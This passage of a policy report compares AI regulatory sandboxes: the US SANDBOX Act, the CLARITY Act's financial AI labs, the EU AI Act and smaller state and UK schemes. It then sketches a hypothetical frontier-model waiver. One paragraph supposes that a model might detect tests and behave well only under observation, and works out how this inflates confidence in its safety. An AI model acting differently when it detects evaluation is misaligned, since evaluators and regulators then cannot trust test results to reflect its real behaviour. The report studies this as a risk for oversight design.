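The bill would create an unusually direct route from waivers to law. Each year the director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them. Members could then put the changes to a vote under a fast-track procedure that limits House debate to two hours. The list could also include rules that the director wanted to repeal "for any reason", and the director would have to explain why rules that agencies had refused to waive should be amended or repealed. The list would have no category for rules that a test had shown to be worth keeping, although regulators also learn from a test that confirms a rule.

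The director could also apply for a waiver on the government's own initiative. If it were granted, any company could ask to use it. This would reduce unfairness between competitors, but it could suspend a rule across an industry for years before anyone had tested the effect.

The bill has made little progress. As of June 2026, the American Institute of Physics tracker *SANDBOX Act of 2025* (2025) listed no cosponsors and no action on the bill since its introduction. Critics still treated it as a live proposal in September.

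### The CLARITY Act: innovation labs for financial firms

The CLARITY Act is mainly about crypto markets, but Senate Republicans added AI innovation labs to the version they released on 22 July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026). The bill contains a separate sandbox run by the two US market regulators, whose definition of innovation includes AI, as Croke Fairchild's *The Agent Economy in CLARITY* (2026) explains.

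Under the U.S. Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act*, six financial regulators, including the Federal Reserve and the CFPB, would each run a lab. A firm they already regulate could propose an "alternative compliance strategy", a different way to meet the purpose of a named regulation. The regulator would have to approve the strategy if the firm showed that it more likely than not met the bill's standards, which include benefiting the public or consumers and posing no risk to national security or systemic risk to finance. During the test, the regulator could enforce the regulation only as the strategy sets out.

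Each test would have an end date and could have limits on its size, scope and growth. The bill requires a test to last at least a year but sets no maximum, and it leaves the procedure for extensions to each regulator. If a regulator had not decided after 240 days, the application would count as approved. The end date and any limits would normally be stated in the approval notice, so it is unclear which terms would bind a firm approved by default, though presumably the firm's own proposals would apply.

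The regulators could still act against fraud, market manipulation and unsafe practices, and could ask a court to stop a test that put consumers in immediate danger. They would report overall findings to Congress each year without naming any firm, but would not have to say whether a waived rule should change.

A Senate motion to take up the CLARITY Act failed 49 to 50 on 15 September 2026 because Democrats and a few Republicans opposed it. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) describes the dispute. The bill was still pending on 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026).

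| | EU AI Act | SANDBOX Act | CLARITY Act's AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a test | Set for each project, extendable, no maximum | 2 years, renewable up to 10 | At least 1 year, extendable, no maximum |
| If the authority is silent | No automatic approval | Agency presumed not to object | Application approved after 240 days |
| Stopping a dangerous test | Authority can suspend it | Revocation only for breach of the agreement | Regulator can go to court |
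| Reporting | Public annual reports; exit reports public only by consent | Annual report to Congress that names participants | Annual reports to Congress without names |
| Route to a general rule | Recommendations in annual reports | Yearly list for Congress, with a fast vote | Lessons learned only |
| Latest known status | In force; national sandboxes due by August 2027 | No action after introduction as of June 2026 | Pending in October 2026 after a failed procedural vote |

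### Smaller schemes in the US and UK

Texas and Utah already have AI sandbox laws. The Texas law, in force since January 2026, allows tests of up to 36 months, which a state department can extend for good cause. Utah's 2024 law allows 12-month tests and one 12-month extension. Each state can relax only its own rules.

In October 2025 the UK government proposed an AI Growth Lab, which would relax selected rules in several sectors under supervision. The government also consulted on a faster way to make successful changes permanent, which would help reduce delays like those in South Korea. The lab was still a proposal when the consultation closed in January 2026. The FCA's AI Live Testing, which began in late 2025, advises financial firms that are ready to use an AI system with real customers. It waives no rules, so the firms have no special terms to give up afterwards.

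### Could a frontier developer take part?

The SANDBOX Act has the broadest eligibility. Any person or company under federal jurisdiction could apply with almost any AI product, so a frontier developer would qualify. But waivers could cover only federal agencies' rules, and most of those concern a use of AI, such as diagnosing disease or flying aircraft. A waiver that let the developer sell a medical assistant would not settle whether the underlying model is safe to release.

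In the EU, a national sandbox could admit a product built on a frontier model. The AI Office may also set up an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, which include many built on general-purpose models. The Council of the EU described a plan to open the EU-level sandbox in 2028, but the final law makes it optional and gives smaller companies priority. Both kinds of sandbox cover AI systems, but the AI Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a sandbox for a chatbot does not clearly suspend those duties.

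The CLARITY Act's labs would exclude most frontier developers because financial regulators do not supervise them. A bank could still test a product that uses a frontier model. Texas and Utah could admit a frontier developer to their sandboxes, but they could offer relief only from state rules.

None of the three main texts has specific provisions on dangerous capabilities, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or the publication of those weights. Under the SANDBOX Act, agencies consider harm to health, damage to consumers' property and deceptive practices. The Act defines a health risk as one that is "likely" to cause harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a model helps someone start an epidemic might not meet that definition, although that risk would be far more serious than most of the harms that are likely.

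A frontier sandbox would also differ from the US framework for government access to new models. In June 2026 an executive order called for voluntary arrangements under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare reported in October. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, though the Lawfare analysis argues that the arrangements work like a licence in practice. Early access gives the government more information but does not exempt the developer from any rules, so no relief expires when the examination ends.

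### The case for the US bills

Supporters argue that many federal rules predate modern AI and block products that would be as safe as existing ones. An agency has little reason to revisit a rule until someone can show that an alternative works. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, the SANDBOX Act would give developers room to test, and regular reports would show Congress which rules companies most often needed waived. The law firm Steptoe thinks waivers could be a critical tool for companies in heavily regulated industries.

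Cruz says in IAPP's *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership with sandbox* that a sandbox "is not a free pass". The bill's text partly supports this claim. Consumers could still sue for damages, companies would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours, and the waiver would cover only the rules it named.

Emergent Energy's metering trial is good evidence for the general idea, because a narrow exemption helped remove a rule that served residents badly. The yearly list for Congress would also address a common failing in the eight cases, where tests ended and nobody had to decide what to do about the rule. OSTP could not change the rules itself, but a fast vote in Congress would partly make up for that.

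The record offers less support for the claim that many companies need waivers, since most of Ofgem's early applicants needed only an explanation of the rules. The bill would let OSTP help applicants identify rules that might block them, but such advice does not require a ten-year programme.

The evidence sent to Congress could also be misleading, because companies would report on their own waivers and the bill requires neither an independent evaluation nor a comparison group to correct for selection bias. The National Taxpayers Union criticises the bill in *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025), but the paper's subtitle calls for better designed sandboxes.

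### The case against them

Opponents of the SANDBOX Act object most to the length and breadth of its exemptions. The National Consumer Law Center signed a letter against the bill because companies could escape federal requirements for up to a decade, according to the center's summary, *Letter opposing S.2750*. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026) calls the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation".

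The bill's text supports this argument. An agency could lose control over its own rule by missing a deadline or losing an appeal, and the appeal would go to an office whose task under the bill is to promote AI development. Renewals would be almost automatic. If every large company had avoided a rule for ten years, the rule might still be law but have little practical effect.

None of the eight schemes formally made selected firms' exemptions permanent, so the record does not show that waivers inevitably become deregulation. South Korea's open-ended permits and the proposal to lift the time limit in the EU's blockchain pilot do show how pressure towards permanence builds. The ten-year Dutch exemptions showed that a long waiver gives companies time without guaranteeing that anyone learns from it.

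Separately, 78 organisations oppose the CLARITY Act's labs. Americans for Financial Reform's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox in Crypto Bill* (2026) argues that the labs could let financial firms use AI without supervision or enforcement and without enough protection for consumers and civil rights. PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026) reports that the groups accept the use of AI in finance but want existing rules to keep applying.

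Regulators could still enforce the alternative strategy and act against fraud and unsafe practices, so the claim that there would be no enforcement goes too far. The concern about discrimination is stronger. In Upstart's case, the lender and an outside auditor disagreed even about how to test for it. If a regulator could not settle that question in 240 days, it would approve the application by default.

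The eight cases contain little evidence of direct harm to customers during a test, but they are a poor way to detect it. The clearest misconduct, at MaNaDr Clinic, came to light long after Singapore's sandbox had closed. The record therefore does not show whether waivers are generally safe or harmful.

### Lessons that carry over to frontier models

Firms leaving a sandbox need ordinary regulation to return to, such as the licences open to start-ups in the FCA's sandbox. A US developer leaving a frontier AI sandbox would have no general federal licence to apply for. Medical or financial rules might apply to particular products, but they would not cover the model's most dangerous capabilities.

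If no rule restricts a model's release, the regulator has nothing to waive. A developer would join the sandbox only for advice, a public endorsement or protection from some other law, and would accept extra duties in return, as Singapore's participants did. Those duties would end with the test, leaving the public with less protection than during it. A government that wants a frontier sandbox therefore needs to write at least a basic rule first, or keep the test's conditions in force until one exists.

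Frequent updates cause another problem, as Upstart's early exit showed. If a frontier developer released a version every three months, a two-year waiver would cover eight versions after the first and a ten-year waiver would cover 40, so approval of the first version would provide little evidence about the last.

Small tests can also miss harm at scale. Suppose 50,000 people each have 20 conversations with a new model, a million in total, and nobody suffers serious harm. If those conversations are independent and typical, the rule of thumb used for Singapore's sandbox puts the true rate below three serious events per million conversations, with 95% confidence. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day could still cause up to 300 such events in that time. A cap on users makes the first test safer, but the developer has to keep monitoring as the cap rises.

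Finally, it is hard to switch off a popular service just because a law is late. Hospitals, software companies and public offices might build their systems around a model during its test. Their customers would then have a stake in an extension, even if they had never heard of the sandbox. The SANDBOX Act would strengthen this pressure by giving companies a near-automatic right to renewal.

### Where the comparison breaks down

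Only a handful of companies develop frontier models. In finance, a regulator can test ten firms and compare them with hundreds of others. A frontier regulator might have one participant and three competitors, so leaving out names would not hide who took part, and an exemption for one company could affect the whole market. But with so few developers, a regulator could also watch every one directly instead of guessing from a selected sample how the others behave.

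A developer that has published a model's weights can take the model off its own servers when the waiver expires, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running or altering it. By contrast, Emergent could go back to the building's main meter, and Singapore could order a clinic to stop taking calls. The decisive test of a model with published weights therefore has to come before release.

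Limits on customers also protect fewer people when the product is a frontier model. A sandbox can require that users be told about the risks, cap their number and make the firm compensate them. These measures work well when a bad product mainly hurts the people who use it. But one user of a frontier model could write malicious software that damages thousands of computers, or seek help with a biological weapon, and the victims would not have agreed to take part. The SANDBOX Act expressly preserves consumers' right to sue but does not mention bystanders, though it leaves unchanged any law that is not waived.

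A model might also behave differently when it detects a test, whereas an electricity meter gives the same reading whether or not a regulator is looking. Companies can behave better under supervision, as Singapore's participants may have done, but with a model the problem can affect every measurement. Suppose it detects the test in 99% of a million conversations and behaves well in all of those. Only the other 10,000 show how it acts when it does not detect a test, and the regulator may not know which ones they are. If they contain no serious event, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such events is three in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the three in a million calculated from the full set.

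A sandbox trial that finds no problems should carry less weight for a frontier model than for an electricity network. A test that does find dangerous behaviour is still informative, and monitoring during ordinary use can catch some of what earlier tests missed.

### One frontier waiver from entry to exit

Suppose a future law requires an outside laboratory to check every new frontier model for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities before release. The check takes eight weeks. A hypothetical developer, Corrie, releases a new version every three months and wants to replace most of these checks with a shorter set of automated tests.

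The regulator gives Corrie an 18-month waiver. The laboratory checks the first version in full before release. Corrie can release later versions as soon as they pass the short tests, and the laboratory checks them in full while people are using them. Until that check is complete, Corrie may offer these versions only through its own servers. The waiver therefore saves time, but it doesn't remove the cost of the laboratory.

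It also lets the regulator see whether the short tests catch the dangers that the full check finds. Five more versions will appear before the waiver ends. Even if the two methods agree on all five, the short tests could still miss up to 45% of dangerous versions in the long run (a 95% upper bound, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), assuming the versions are independent and all five are dangerous. If some are harmless, the regulator will learn even less about missed dangers. The regulator can improve the comparison by running the short tests on older models that the laboratory has already found dangerous.

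The end date limits how much depends on this weak early evidence. After 18 months, the regulator has results from six versions. With a ten-year waiver, Corrie could release dozens more before anyone had to reconsider. Six months would be too short, because it would cover only one or two updates.

**The update rule** first matters in month nine, when the fourth version scores above an agreed threshold on tests of cyberattack skills and Corrie must wait for the full check. If the waiver had covered every version automatically, that version would have gone straight to users. If every version had needed the regulator's consent and each review had taken six weeks, Corrie would have saved only two weeks per release compared with the ordinary rule. With tests agreed in advance, Corrie can release routine updates without waiting and has to hold back only the worrying one. The tests also need revision,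 since the fourth version might have a dangerous skill that nobody thought to test for.

**The duty to decide** begins before the waiver runs out. The regulator must publish a draft decision by month 12, and a final one by month 18, to keep, replace or amend the full check. The law lets the regulator change this part of the rule itself, as Ofgem could with the metering code, so Corrie does not have to wait for legislators. If the regulator needs more time, it can extend the waiver once, for six months, and must publish its reasons. Without this duty, Corrie could complete a useful test and the regulator could still keep the old rule for Corrie's competitors without reconsidering it.

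**The exit report** appears in month 16, while people can still comment on the draft decision. It names Corrie and lists every version, both sets of test results, the number of users and any serious incidents. The regulator withholds details that would help an attacker. If Corrie could veto publication, as companies can under the EU act, outsiders might see only a favourable summary. Anonymous totals like those proposed in the CLARITY Act would make little sense with one participant.

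**The default on expiry** determines what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. Here the waiver lapses, so Corrie can keep running versions that the laboratory has cleared, but every new one needs the full check first. The end date is easier to enforce because customers keep their service, though they wait longer for improvements. If the waiver continued until the law changed, as with South Korea's technology permits, Corrie would benefit from delay. If every version had to go offline, the regulator would face strong pressure to extend the waiver.

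**The wind-down plan** covers a more urgent ending. Suppose the laboratory finds, three weeks after release, that the third version gives useful help with a biological weapon. Corrie must move customers back to the second version within 48 hours. It has kept that version ready and rehearsed the switch, because the Dutch energy projects showed that an exit plan required at entry may not work when needed. Corrie must also report any harmful help the third version may already have given. No plan could undo that help or recall published weights, so some versions would still need the full check before anyone outside Corrie could use them. The regulator might reasonably limit this waiver to risks less severe than biological ones.

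The case for these terms varies in strength:

| Design choice | What the cases support | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| End date of 18 months | A deadline gave Emergent a reason to propose a rule in time | The right length for a frontier model |
| Tests agreed in advance for updates | Upstart's exit shows that case-by-case review can be too slow | That agreed tests would catch new dangers; medical regulators have only begun to develop such plans |
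| Duty to decide on the rule | Emergent's trial led to reform through a body that could change the rule; South Korea shows how a weaker duty allows delay | That a regulator would decide well on so few versions |
| Public exit report | Missing figures make several of the eight schemes hard to judge | That publication would improve the rule, and that a censored report would tell outsiders enough |
| Lapse by default | Exemptions were easier to end when customers could keep their service | That customers would accept an older model |
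| Rehearsed wind-down | Dutch projects had no workable way to hand over their networks | That a rehearsal would work in an emergency, and that 48 hours is fast enough |
| No published weights before a full check | No case tested this | The whole restriction, which follows from the fact that nobody can recall the copies |
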